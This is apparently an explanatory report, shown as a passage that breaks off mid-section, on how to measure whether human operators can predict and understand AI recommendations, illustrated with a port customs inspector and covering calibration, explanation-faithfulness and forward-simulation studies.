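# Measuring whether human operators can predict and understand AI recommendations

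## What predictability and understandability mean for a person receiving AI advice

An AI recommendation is an output that proposes a judgement or an action and leaves the decision to a person. A radiologist may receive one about a shadow on a scan, an air traffic controller about two aircraft on converging paths, and a military officer about an object that may be a lawful target. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and must decide whether to act on it. Employers, regulators and armed forces tend to expect operators to know roughly what the system will recommend, why, and when it is likely to be wrong. Checking whether operators know these things is hard because the knowledge is in their heads, concerns a system whose workings may be unclear even to its designers, and may hold in one setting but not in another.

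Governments have raised the question most explicitly in talks on autonomous weapons. A Group of Governmental Experts has met formally since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) records that states there have treated an operator's understanding of a weapon as a key to using it lawfully. UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Some of the technology under discussion only gives advice. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) notes that a system is not autonomous as such if it detects a target with machine learning and presents it to a person, who then decides whether to engage.

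*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, sets out to define predictability and understandability, the two qualities that delegates kept asking for. In short, AI "should do what we expect it to do", and for intelligible reasons.

### The port inspector

A port inspector has 100 containers to clear and can search each one or let it through. An AI system recommends "inspect" for 20 of them and "pass" for the other 80. A recommendation is right if it is "inspect" for a container that holds contraband or "pass" for one that doesn't. The system is right on 90 of the 100 containers, while the inspector working alone would be right on 80.

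These figures do not show how many of the system's ten errors are needless searches and how many are missed contraband, or whether the inspector would misjudge the same containers without the system. The inspector does not know which ten recommendations are wrong.

### Three senses of predictability

Predictability is how far people can anticipate a system's behaviour or its effects. Holland Michel distinguishes technical predictability, operational predictability and the predictability of outcomes.

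Technical predictability is the degree to which a system performs in use as it did in testing. At the port, it would mean that a system that was right on 90 per cent of the test containers stays close to 90 per cent on the quay. The usual threat is a change in the data. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), on how armed forces judge whether a technology is ready, raises the case of a model that does well in development and then meets entirely new data patterns in a real conflict. A port has milder versions of this problem, such as a new shipping line or a change in how exporters pack fruit. Somebody could track technical predictability by counting right and wrong recommendations, without knowing how the system works, but the count would miss errors among the containers marked "pass" if inspectors never opened them.

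Operational predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's individual actions. When the system only advises, its actions are its recommendations, so predictability means that the inspector can say beforehand whether the system will mark container 47 "inspect" or "pass". The inspector may be unable to do this because they don't know what is about to arrive, and any system that responds to its surroundings is unpredictable to that extent. With machine learning, the inspector may be unable to predict the recommendation even with the full cargo manifest, because the process that turns the manifest into a recommendation is obscure.

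An inspector who receives AI advice needs a fair idea of which kinds of container draw which recommendation, and of where the recommendations deserve doubt. Perfect operational predictability would not be desirable, because an inspector who could foresee every recommendation would learn nothing from receiving it.

Predictability of outcomes concerns the effects of using the system, and in Holland Michel's account it depends on both technical and operational predictability. At the port, the outcomes include contraband reaching the city and lorries queuing for hours behind needless searches. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, says in a podcast by Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021), *Predictability & understanding technology*, that understanding the technology is a building block, and that the user has to add knowledge of the particular context before anticipating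 what will happen. The outcomes of a recommendation also depend on the operator. A wrong "pass" does no harm if the inspector opens the container anyway, so forecasting the outcomes requires predicting what the inspector will do.

A system can be predictable in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose a crude system recommends "inspect" for every refrigerated container and "pass" for everything else. The inspector can predict every recommendation, but if smugglers switch to dry containers, the system's accuracy collapses and nothing on the screen looks different. A second system might be right on 90 per cent of containers every month for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The port authority can predict the month's total number of errors quite well, but the inspector cannot tell whether the recommendation for a particular container is one of them. A claim that a system is "predictable"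 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting, what they are predicting, and under what operating conditions (the environment, the task, the time limits and any adversaries).

### Why a reliable system can still fail unpredictably

*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary based on a survey of experts, distinguishes reliability from predictability, though people often use the words as synonyms. Reliability is the extent to which a system does or does not fail. Predictability concerns what the system will do, which can include failing. A scanner that breaks down whenever it rains is unreliable but predictable, and an inspector can plan around it by checking the weather.

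The opposite combination causes more trouble. An inspector who knows that a model is right 90 times in 100 on average knows roughly how many errors to expect, but not which recommendations will be wrong. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) argues that where the errors fall may defy human intuition. A model can match or beat people on average and still make errors that look nonsensical to them, because it arrives at its outputs differently. The paper also calls such errors predictable, given the probabilistic nature of the method. A statistician can predict that some odd errors will occur, but that is of little use to an inspector facing one container.

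Testing helps soldiers anticipate only the errors that show up in tests. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests reveal that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that mistake. But if no test included hot radiators and an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of them for people, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack.

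Suppose that one container in every 1,000 holds a kind of load that the port's system reliably gets wrong. If testers try the system on 1,000 containers chosen at random, the chance that none of them holds such a load is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, and the test would then miss the problem completely. A port that handles 5,000 containers a week would receive about five such loads a week.

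In *Known Unknowns*, a later UNIDIR study of data problems in military systems, Holland Michel (2021) calls failures of this type "known unknowns" because people can be sure that some will occur but cannot say in advance what they will be. Spazian and colleagues list the most common data issues behind them as incomplete, low-quality or false data and mismatches between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. They also mention hidden interactions between a system's parts or between systems, which can produce effects that no test of a single part would reveal.

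AI systems can be hard to predict even when they work as designed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of large language models in military decision-making, calls this the "predictability problem," a phrase borrowed from earlier work by Taddeo and colleagues. The study treats unpredictability as inherent in language models but argues that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both can be true because more testing uncovers more errors without finding them all.

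### Understandability and its neighbours

Understandability is how well a given person can grasp what a system does and why, relative to what the task requires. Specifying the person is the most important part of this definition because it distinguishes understandability from explanation, transparency and trust, which people often confuse with it.

An explanation is information that comes with an output to show what the output was based on. An operator can receive an explanation and understand nothing, or be misled by it. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on military AI for a Canadian think tank, describes one popular technique, the surrogate model. Engineers take the outputs of an opaque system and fit a simpler model to them, such as a short decision tree, which a person can read. Because the tree only approximates the system, an inspector who studies it learns how the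 tree behaves, and the real system may differ on the container that matters. Marijan cites scholars who call the result "ersatz understanding".

Transparency means access to information about the system. Marijan shows that the word has many meanings in diplomacy, from governments disclosing test results to one another to a military making its systems knowable to its own operators. Access does not guarantee understanding. A port could give its inspector all the millions of numbers inside a neural network without helping the inspector understand anything more about container 47.

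*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* states that operators need to understand why a system produces a recommendation, but acknowledges that tracing how an input leads to an output can be "functionally impossible" in a complex network. If understanding why requires a full trace, nobody can meet the requirement for such a network, including engineers. Minor and colleagues ask for less. They think a user should be able to give a working account of the system and, for a weapon, say what external conditions will trigger it to apply force. The user need not follow the code, just as people on a video call need not know how the software works. "Things that look like tanks" is not an adequate answer, because it doesn't specify what the machine will identify as a tank. Under the official British defence definition, which appears in *The UK's AI Principles*, the level of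 understanding a person needs depends on the role and the system.

A working account of this kind is close to what psychologists call a mental model, a person's idea of how a system behaves, which may be wrong in detail and still useful. For example, the inspector may believe that the system "dislikes" containers whose weight does not match the declared cargo. This belief could help the inspector predict the recommendations even if it describes the mathematics poorly.

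Trust is an attitude toward a system that a person can hold with or without understanding it. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that trust has never required transparency. People trust other people without being able to see into their minds. A dog's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood attributes much of this trust to familiarity, so an opaque system that has performed as intended under a great many test conditions could reasonably earn trust in its capability and reliability.

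That argument refutes the view that an operator must see inside a system before relying on it. It is less useful to the inspector with a doubtful container, because a good record supports confidence in the system's average performance, and the inspector has to judge a single case. Wood partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that trust built on familiarity may not translate directly into the ability to predict, which requires some technical knowledge.

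Older research on automation had already separated these ideas. Thomas Sheridan's list of seven causes of trust has separate entries for reliability and understandability, according to Modern War Institute's *Laplace's Demon and the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*. A model that Muir published in 1994 is more directly useful for measurement because it
distinguishes an operator's confidence in a prediction from the prediction's accuracy. As *Measuring Human Performance in the Field* (Dolgov, Kaltenbach and colleagues, 2017) summarises it, an operator predicts what the system will do, has some level of confidence in that prediction, and turns out to be accurate or not when the system acts. A researcher who records only how confident an inspector feels will miss the cases where the inspector is confident but wrong.

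### What understandability depends on

According to Holland Michel, understandability depends on both the system and the person using it. The system factors are its complexity and the opacity of its method, and the human factors are expertise, workload, the interface, experience with the system, and trust.

At the port, people have different kinds of expertise. A customs officer who has read manifests for twenty years may spot an absurd recommendation that the system's engineer would accept, while the engineer may recognise a software fault that the officer would mistake for a judgement. Workload also limits how much anyone can absorb. If each recommendation comes with an explanation that takes 30 seconds to read, 100 containers require 50 minutes of reading, and an inspector with half an hour will skip much of it.

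The interface determines what information reaches the operator. Puscas describes it as the physical link between person and machine, and insists that it works as a means of control only if it is usable and the operator is adequately trained. Adding more information does not guarantee better control. Puscas considers dashboards that display part of the AI's process worthwhile, but says they also add complexity that can compromise the control they should support.

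Operators build a mental model of a system through experience, and that model becomes less useful when the system changes. Puscas warns that systems that keep learning while in use require extra training, because operators must keep their mental models and expectations up to date. An inspector who learned how such a system behaves in spring may have an outdated model of it by autumn.

Sheridan lists understandability as a cause of trust, but trust also affects understanding. An inspector who trusts the system too much stops looking at the reasons for its recommendations, and one who trusts it too little may dismiss them unread. A researcher who finds that trusting operators also understand the system better therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the trust or the understanding came first.

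How well a person understands a recommendation also depends on when they examine it. Spazian and colleagues point out that people must also make sense of a system's behaviour after its use, to establish why it acted as it did and whether those responsible had reasonably anticipated the effects. An investigator with a week and a complete log may understand a recommendation that the inspector had ten seconds to judge.

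### The call for standard metrics

*UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI* lists the five avenues for action that end Holland Michel's report. One is to develop standardised metrics for grading systems on both predictability and understandability. In the press release for the report, UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), the institute acknowledged that it was not yet clear enough how the appropriate thresholds could be measured or enforced.

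Yet Holland Michel was unsure how to quantify a person's "capacity for understanding" or the complexity of an environment. This doubt is serious because what is being measured depends on both. A year later, Spazian and colleagues, including Holland Michel, wrote that predictability and understandability are "not static or universally measurable qualities".

A car's fuel economy depends on the driver and the road as well as the car, so regulators test every car on the same standard driving cycle. Grading the port's system in the same way would require specifying a standard inspector and a standard port. Years of service would be a poor measure of the inspector, because long service with an older system may teach the wrong habits. The port could be measured by its number of cargo types or shipping lines, but neither number would account for smugglers, who study the inspections and adapt.

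Minor and colleagues want users to be able to give a working account of a system, which suggests a test that could replace the scale. An evaluator could ask an operator what will and will not trigger a particular system, then compare the answers with what the system does. The result would apply only to that operator and that system under the conditions tested. Someone would still have to decide how good the operator's account needs to be, and Marijan, writing more than four years after Holland Michel's report, lists that as an open question.

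## Scores computed from the AI system alone

A port authority can score its inspection system without involving inspectors in the test. Engineers run the system on containers that customs officers have already opened and compare its recommendations with what the officers found. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, rely heavily on such scores. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim named this approach functionally grounded evaluation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which tests whether more accurate explanations help people, notes that the approach "bypasses humans entirely".

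### Consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve scores for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. They group the scores under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Unlike these agents, the port's system only gives advice, but the formulas still work if a right recommendation counts as a success.

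Outcome consistency measures whether repeated attempts at one task end the same way. Researchers run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. Then:

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Each task contributes 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Here p(1 − p) is the variance of a success-or-failure result and 0.25 is its maximum, so the formula simplifies to (2p − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. If an airline's agent grants a refund in three out of five identical requests, that task contributes 0.04. Anyone comparing scores should use the published formula, because an earlier preprint stated the calculation wrongly.

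If the port's system is right about the same 90 of 100 containers every time engineers run it, its outcome consistency is 1. A system that was wrong about every container on every run would also score 1. A system with a 90 per cent chance of being right about each container on each run would score about 0.64 over many runs, although its average accuracy is the same as that of the port's system. Engineers can study the ten errors that the port's system repeats and may find a common feature, such as a type of cargo. The inspector benefits only if the engineers find such a pattern and pass it on.

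### Confidence as a measure of predictability

The three scores that Rabanser and colleagues place under predictability also require the agent to give its confidence that it has succeeded, as a number between 0 and 1.

Calibration compares confidence with results on average. Researchers sort the tasks into bins by confidence and look at the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of successes:

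Calibration = 1 − sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |share of successes − mean confidence|

Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Researchers pair every success with every failure:

Discrimination = share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence

The Brier score combines the two. With c for the confidence on a task and y for the result (1 for success, 0 for failure):

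Brier-based score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier-based score alone as their overall figure for predictability.

Suppose the port's system attaches a confidence of 90 per cent to each of the 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. All of them fall into one bin, where the mean confidence and the share of right recommendations are both 0.9, so calibration is a perfect 1. The squared error is 0.01 for each right recommendation and 0.81 for each of the ten wrong ones. These errors total 9 and average 0.09, so the Brier-based score is 0.91. But each of the 900 pairs of a right and a wrong recommendation is a tie. Counting a tie as half, which is the usual convention, gives a discrimination of 0.5, the level of chance. (The formula as printed would give 0, because ties add nothing to it.) The inspector can infer that about ten recommendations are wrong, but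 not which ones.

A system with the same accuracy could instead use two levels of confidence. For example, it might report 95 per cent confidence in 80 recommendations, of which 76 are right, and 70 per cent confidence in the other 20, of which 14 are right.

| | 90% on every container | 95% on 80 containers, 70% on 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 10 (4 at 95%, 6 at 70%) |
| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
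| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Brier-based score | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Errors among 20 containers picked for rechecking | 2 on average, picking at random | 6, picking those at 70% |

An inspector with time to recheck 20 containers would catch three times as many errors with the two-level system. But its Brier-based score is only 0.01 higher, so a buyer who compared the systems on that score alone would see almost no difference.

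Rabanser and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary code-review agent that reports about 70 per cent confidence in every review. They add that discrimination can be useful even when calibration is poor. If every confidence figure is too high but the figures are in the right order, a team can still accept the top half and send the rest to a person.

"Predictability" here therefore means that the system's stated confidence matches its success. No operator forecasts anything in these tests. The agent doesn't either, because the researchers ask for its confidence after it has finished the task, with the full record of its work available to it. A high score would give an inspector a useful signal of when to doubt a recommendation, but not operational predictability, the ability to say beforehand what the system will recommend. The crude rule of searching every refrigerated container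 is fully predictable in this operational sense, but it produces no confidence figure to score.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need user studies to learn which ways of presenting uncertainty lead people to rely on an agent appropriately. They also accept lower reliability where a person reviews the output first. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, they write, "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system". That holds only if the reviewer can catch the failures. If the system showed 90 per cent for every container, the figure would not help the port's inspector find them.

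### Results for 15 models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran each task five times, with deliberate randomness switched off where possible.

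Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Calibration, which measures how well a model estimates how often it succeeds, had improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, which measures how well a model identifies the tasks it fails, had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

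The gains on τ-bench started from a low level. Most models were still badly overconfident, and for most of them, excluding low-confidence tasks raised accuracy no more than excluding tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. τ-bench also has only 26 distinct tasks, so a few failures can shift the discrimination score considerably. On GAIA, where the trend was flat, most models' confidence scores distinguished successes from failures to a modest degree.

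These scores are reliable only if the answers researchers check against are correct. When an agent solves a task but a faulty answer key marks it as a failure, the agent looks overconfident. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks improved the predictability scores of almost all the agents, and calibration improved most. At a port, researchers have no answers to check against for "pass" containers that nobody opened.

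### Whether an explanation matches the system

For understandability, researchers mostly score explanations. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a seminar where specialists tried to agree on how to evaluate explanations. The participants put two technical checks, faithfulness and stability, ahead of any study with users. Faithfulness, which the report calls fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the system's output. Stability means that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. Doing these checks first makes sense because an inspector can misjudge the system despite perfectly understanding a surrogate model that approximates it.

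*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers therefore test an explanation's faithfulness indirectly, most often by removing features from the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two measures of this kind. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when researchers remove the features that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those features.

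Suppose the port's system gives container 47 a 0.90 probability of holding contraband, and the explanation lists the declared weight and the shipper. Engineers delete both entries and the probability falls to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.60. They then restore the two entries and delete everything else, and the probability falls only to 0.80. Sufficiency is the size of this second drop, 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this one scores well on both.

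The two tests can also disagree. A system might recommend "inspect" if a container's weight looks wrong or if its shipper is on a watch list. When both apply, an explanation that names only the weight passes the sufficiency test, because the weight alone triggers the recommendation. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the shipper still triggers the recommendation after engineers remove the weight. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) covers cases where such measures rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

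Removing features also creates inputs that the system was never meant to handle. A manifest with no weight listed may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the input is unusual and not because the weight mattered. Sun lists this among the weaknesses of removal tests, along with the loss of useful context. Another check compares the sum of all the features' importance scores with the change in output from some baseline input. Some explanation methods produce scores that add up to this change by design, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that these methods pass the check trivially.

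Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing an explanation with an answer they already know. In one test, they insert a word into the input and, if the output changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. Engineers at the port could add "live animals" to a manifest. If the recommendation changes from "pass" to "inspect" and the explanation mentions only the weight, the explanation is unfaithful. The test covers only the changes that the engineers think to make.

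An explanation that overlaps with the passages people have marked as important resembles human reasoning, so Sun treats overlap as evidence of plausibility. Overlap does not measure faithfulness, because the system may have relied on a detail that no customs officer would consider relevant, and a faithful explanation would then score badly.

Success on one faithfulness measure does not guarantee success on another. Sun and co-workers trained language models to produce step-by-step reasoning that scored better on one measure, but the gains did not consistently carry over to others. A review of 160 publications, which Timo Speith presented at the seminar, found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI, so a developer who reports one favourable score may have had many to pick from.

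### Rosenfeld's four measures

An explanation with 2,000 rules would be useless to an inspector, even if it were faithful. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes four measures that account for size and stability as well as accuracy.

The first score, D, is the performance gap between an opaque system and the best transparent model for the same job, such as a short list of rules. In Rosenfeld's example, an opaque cancer detector is right 99.5 per cent of the time and a transparent model is right 95.5 per cent of the time, so D is 0.04. The designers must decide whether four percentage points of accuracy justify giving up a model that people can read. If D is zero, Rosenfeld recommends the transparent model.

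However, two equally accurate models can give an operator different recommendations. Two systems at the port could each be right about 90 containers and wrong about a different ten, so they would disagree about 20. D would be zero, but the rules of one system would be a poor guide to the other's recommendations.

R is the number of rules in the explanation, and Rosenfeld turns it into a penalty on the system's performance:

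Penalty = λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if there are no more than c rules

Here c is the number of rules an explanation can have without a penalty, and λ is the penalty for each further rule. With λ at 0.005 and c at 1, an explanation with five rules incurs a penalty of 0.02, so a system that is correct for 90 per cent of containers would score 0.88. If c is 5, there is no penalty. F uses the same formula, with the number of input features used to construct the explanation in place of the number of rules. Rosenfeld suggests that c might be about seven for both, based on a 1956 psychology paper on how much people can keep in mind at once.

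S measures stability. Engineers make small random changes to the data, generate the explanation again, and calculate how similar the two versions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The penalty is λ × (1 − similarity). If the first explanation cites weight, shipper and route and the second cites weight, shipper and cargo type, they share two of four distinct features, so their Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, is 0.5. With λ at 0.02, the penalty would be 0.01.

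Rosenfeld wants such measures because user studies can suffer from confirmation bias. Researchers who want to show that their explanation works may design a study that favors it, and participants may be satisfied with an explanation that has little to do with the system. This is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction alone. But the formulas need values for λ and c, and Rosenfeld calls for user studies to set them. Researchers can't determine from the system alone whether a sixth rule makes an explanation harder to use, or whether it does so equally for an experienced customs officer and a trainee.

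### Language models in place of people

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it makes an observer better at predicting the model's output for similar inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability. They originally measured it with forward simulation, in which a person predicts the system's output for a new case. Because recruiting people is slow and expensive, some researchers now use a large language model as the predictor instead. *ConSim* (2025) introduced a version of this automated measure for large-scale experiments.

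The calculation compares how well the language model, known as the simulator, predicts another model's outputs with and without explanations. For example, the other model might be a classifier that assigns professions to people based on short biographies. Researchers give the simulator a description of the task, some biographies with the professions the classifier assigned, and explanations of those outputs. The simulator then predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, which come without explanations. Its score is the share of predictions that are correct. The researchers repeat the test without any explanations, and the difference between the two scores measures the explanations' effect.

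In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the *ConSim* experiments with more datasets, types of explanation and simulators. Explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the four simulators. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators were mostly doing the original task themselves. They had chosen the test cases so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. A simulator that always gave the correct answer would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and category names, with no explanations or examples of the model's behaviour. Reaching 0.7 requires matching at least 40 per cent of the model's errors, so the simulators and the model apparently tended to misclassify the same texts.

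The quality of the explanation also made little difference. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another used "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotion labels, such as anger and annoyance, where the answers were harder for the simulator to predict without them.

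*ConSim* has a safeguard against this shortcut. Researchers can replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested the safeguard with an explanation that only names the category, in effect telling the simulator that one of the labels stands for "surgeon". This explanation reveals nothing about how the model reaches its outputs, but it beat every other concept-based method they tested.

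The simulators in these experiments had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger models may behave differently. The results also don't prove that simulators never use explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more heavily on the model's errors, using several simulators and unfamiliar tasks, and including the empty explanation as a check. Even a simulator that passed these checks would be a poor substitute for an inspector, because it reads every word of a long prompt and isn't under pressure to clear a queue of lorries.

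### Uses and gaps

Computing scores takes fewer resources than running experiments on people. Poché and colleagues needed 590 hours on a powerful AI chip and no participants. Engineers can also repeat the same test on the same data as often as they like, whereas an inspector who has taken a test once will remember some of it.

This makes computed scores useful for comparing versions of a system. If the supplier updates the port's system, engineers can rerun 1,000 archived containers over a weekend and check whether discrimination has fallen. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue for retesting after every such change. They hold that a reliability claim requires a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, its instructions or its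 tools.

The scores leave out the operator. Suppose the update raises discrimination from 0.50 to 0.72, as in the table above. The port benefits only if the screen displays the confidence figure, the inspector notices it and treats 70 per cent as a reason to look again, and there is time to open the container. A faithfulness score is also the same whether the inspector is a trainee or a veteran, and whether the morning is quiet or busy.

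In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report that few researchers test their methods on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database, but only 253 had phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. They read these and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the rest, 128 had tested their methods on people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. The other 109 used such phrases but had not tested their methods on anyone.

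The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for particular pairs of words and would miss a paper whose abstract said that "40 radiologists tried the tool". Suh and colleagues calculate that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers that tested with users, the share would be only 7 per cent. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. The two studies cover different sets of papers, so one figure can't be used to correct the other, but in both studies most papers had no such test.

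Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many relied on students although the intended users were pilots, doctors or security specialists. Some only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable, which does not show whether they could have predicted its outputs.

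## Experiments in which people predict what the AI will say

In forward simulation at the port, a researcher hides the system's recommendation for a container and asks an inspector to predict it. The test measures operational predictability for one person at a time. Many researchers also treat the result as evidence of understanding, reasoning that someone who can predict what a system will do must understand something about how it works.

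### How the test works

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed the test in 2017, suggested showing a person an input with an explanation and asking for the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations give the answer away. One popular method, LIME, lists the features that pushed the output up or down and also gives the predicted probability, so a participant need only read it off. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained cases apart from the test cases. Their forward test ran as follows:

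1. Participants studied 16 cases, each with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the earlier ones.
3. They returned to the original 16 cases, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the model's output for the same new cases again.

As in the automated version of the test, the score for the explanations is the gain in accuracy over the round without them. A small weakness is that participants study the 16 cases twice, so some of the gain may come from seeing them a second time.

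In counterfactual simulation, the participant knows the system's output for one case, and the researcher changes the input and asks them to predict the new output. For example, suppose a port's system recommends inspecting a container whose declared weight does not match its cargo. The inspector must predict whether the system would still recommend inspection if the weight did match.

Hase and Bansal ran this variant too, partly on film reviews that a model had rated positive or negative. Participants made their predictions once without explanations and once with an explanation of the original rating. In one case, the model rated a review positive when it described a film as "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", but negative when those phrases were changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". After seeing explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 answers right, about as many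 as they would have by guessing. One of the explanations attributed the positive rating to the word "bittersweet", which gave participants no information about how the model would rate a review without that word.

Across both variants, 32 undergraduates tried five kinds of explanation on film reviews and on census records. Of 20 comparisons of accuracy with and without explanations, only two showed a clear gain. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the census records, and explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised it by about 10 in the counterfactual test. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, chance alone would produce one such result in 20 on average. The margins of error were also wide, mostly 8 to 12 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

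The choice of altered cases also affects the result. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), language models explained their own answers, and the explanations helped people predict answers to altered questions. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had altered the questions. The explanations also reduced a tendency to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Hong and Roth's later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used a language model as the predictor and left open how closely it matches people.

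### Why raw accuracy misleads

The port's system recommends "pass" for 80 of 100 containers. Someone who has never seen the system can predict "pass" every time and score 80 per cent. An inspector who scores 85 per cent has therefore gained only five points out of a possible 20. Researchers can correct for this by calculating how much of the remaining gap a person has closed:

Share of the gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

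With a baseline of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.85, the share is 0.05/0.20, or a quarter.

Two people with the same corrected figure can still make different errors. One inspector might predict "inspect" for five containers and be right about all of them. Another might predict "inspect" for 15 and be right about ten. Both score 85 per cent, but the first foresaw a quarter of the system's "inspect" recommendations and the second foresaw half.

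People with expertise can also do the original task themselves instead of predicting what the system will do, a shortcut that language models seem to take as simulators. A customs officer who could always tell which containers hold contraband, and who assumed that the system could too, would correctly predict its recommendations for 90 of 100 containers without knowing anything about it. The officer's ten mistakes would all be on containers that the system gets wrong.

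Hase and Bansal balanced the test cases so that neither shortcut would work. At the port, engineers could draw 25 containers of each kind from the archive: containers with contraband that the system flagged, containers with contraband that it passed, harmless containers that it passed, and harmless containers that it flagged. Always predicting "pass" would then score 50 per cent, and so would always predicting the correct decision. However, half of the recommendations in such a test are wrong, compared with one in ten in the port's daily work, so the score no longer measures how often an inspector would foresee the system's recommendation on an ordinary day.

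### Credit for near misses

Participants are less likely to guess right by chance when a system can choose among many actions, but then almost every prediction is wrong. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict an AI player's next move in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Ten participants named the right square on the first prediction, and three did on each of the next two. On the last prediction, where the AI had an obvious winning move, about nine in ten were right. When nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right, researchers cannot tell whether one kind of explanation works better than another.

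Their remedy was to give partial credit, using the AI's own estimate of how good each move was. They propose four measures:

- Loss in value is the AI's estimate for its chosen move minus its estimate for the move the participant predicted.
- Loss in rank is how many places the predicted move falls below the AI's choice when the AI's estimates put all the moves in order.
- Letter grades simplify the ranks. A move among the AI's top four earns an A, the next four earn a B, and so on down to an F for anything below sixteenth.
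- Rank overlap treats the predictions of a whole group as votes and compares the resulting order with the AI's order.

Two wrong predictions can be equally far off in rank but not in value. On the first prediction, the AI valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second-best at 0.2009. On the next, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. A participant who picked the second-best square both times was off by one rank each time, but by 0.011 in value the first time and 0.043 the second. The first mistake was more forgivable because the AI's values for the two squares were much closer.

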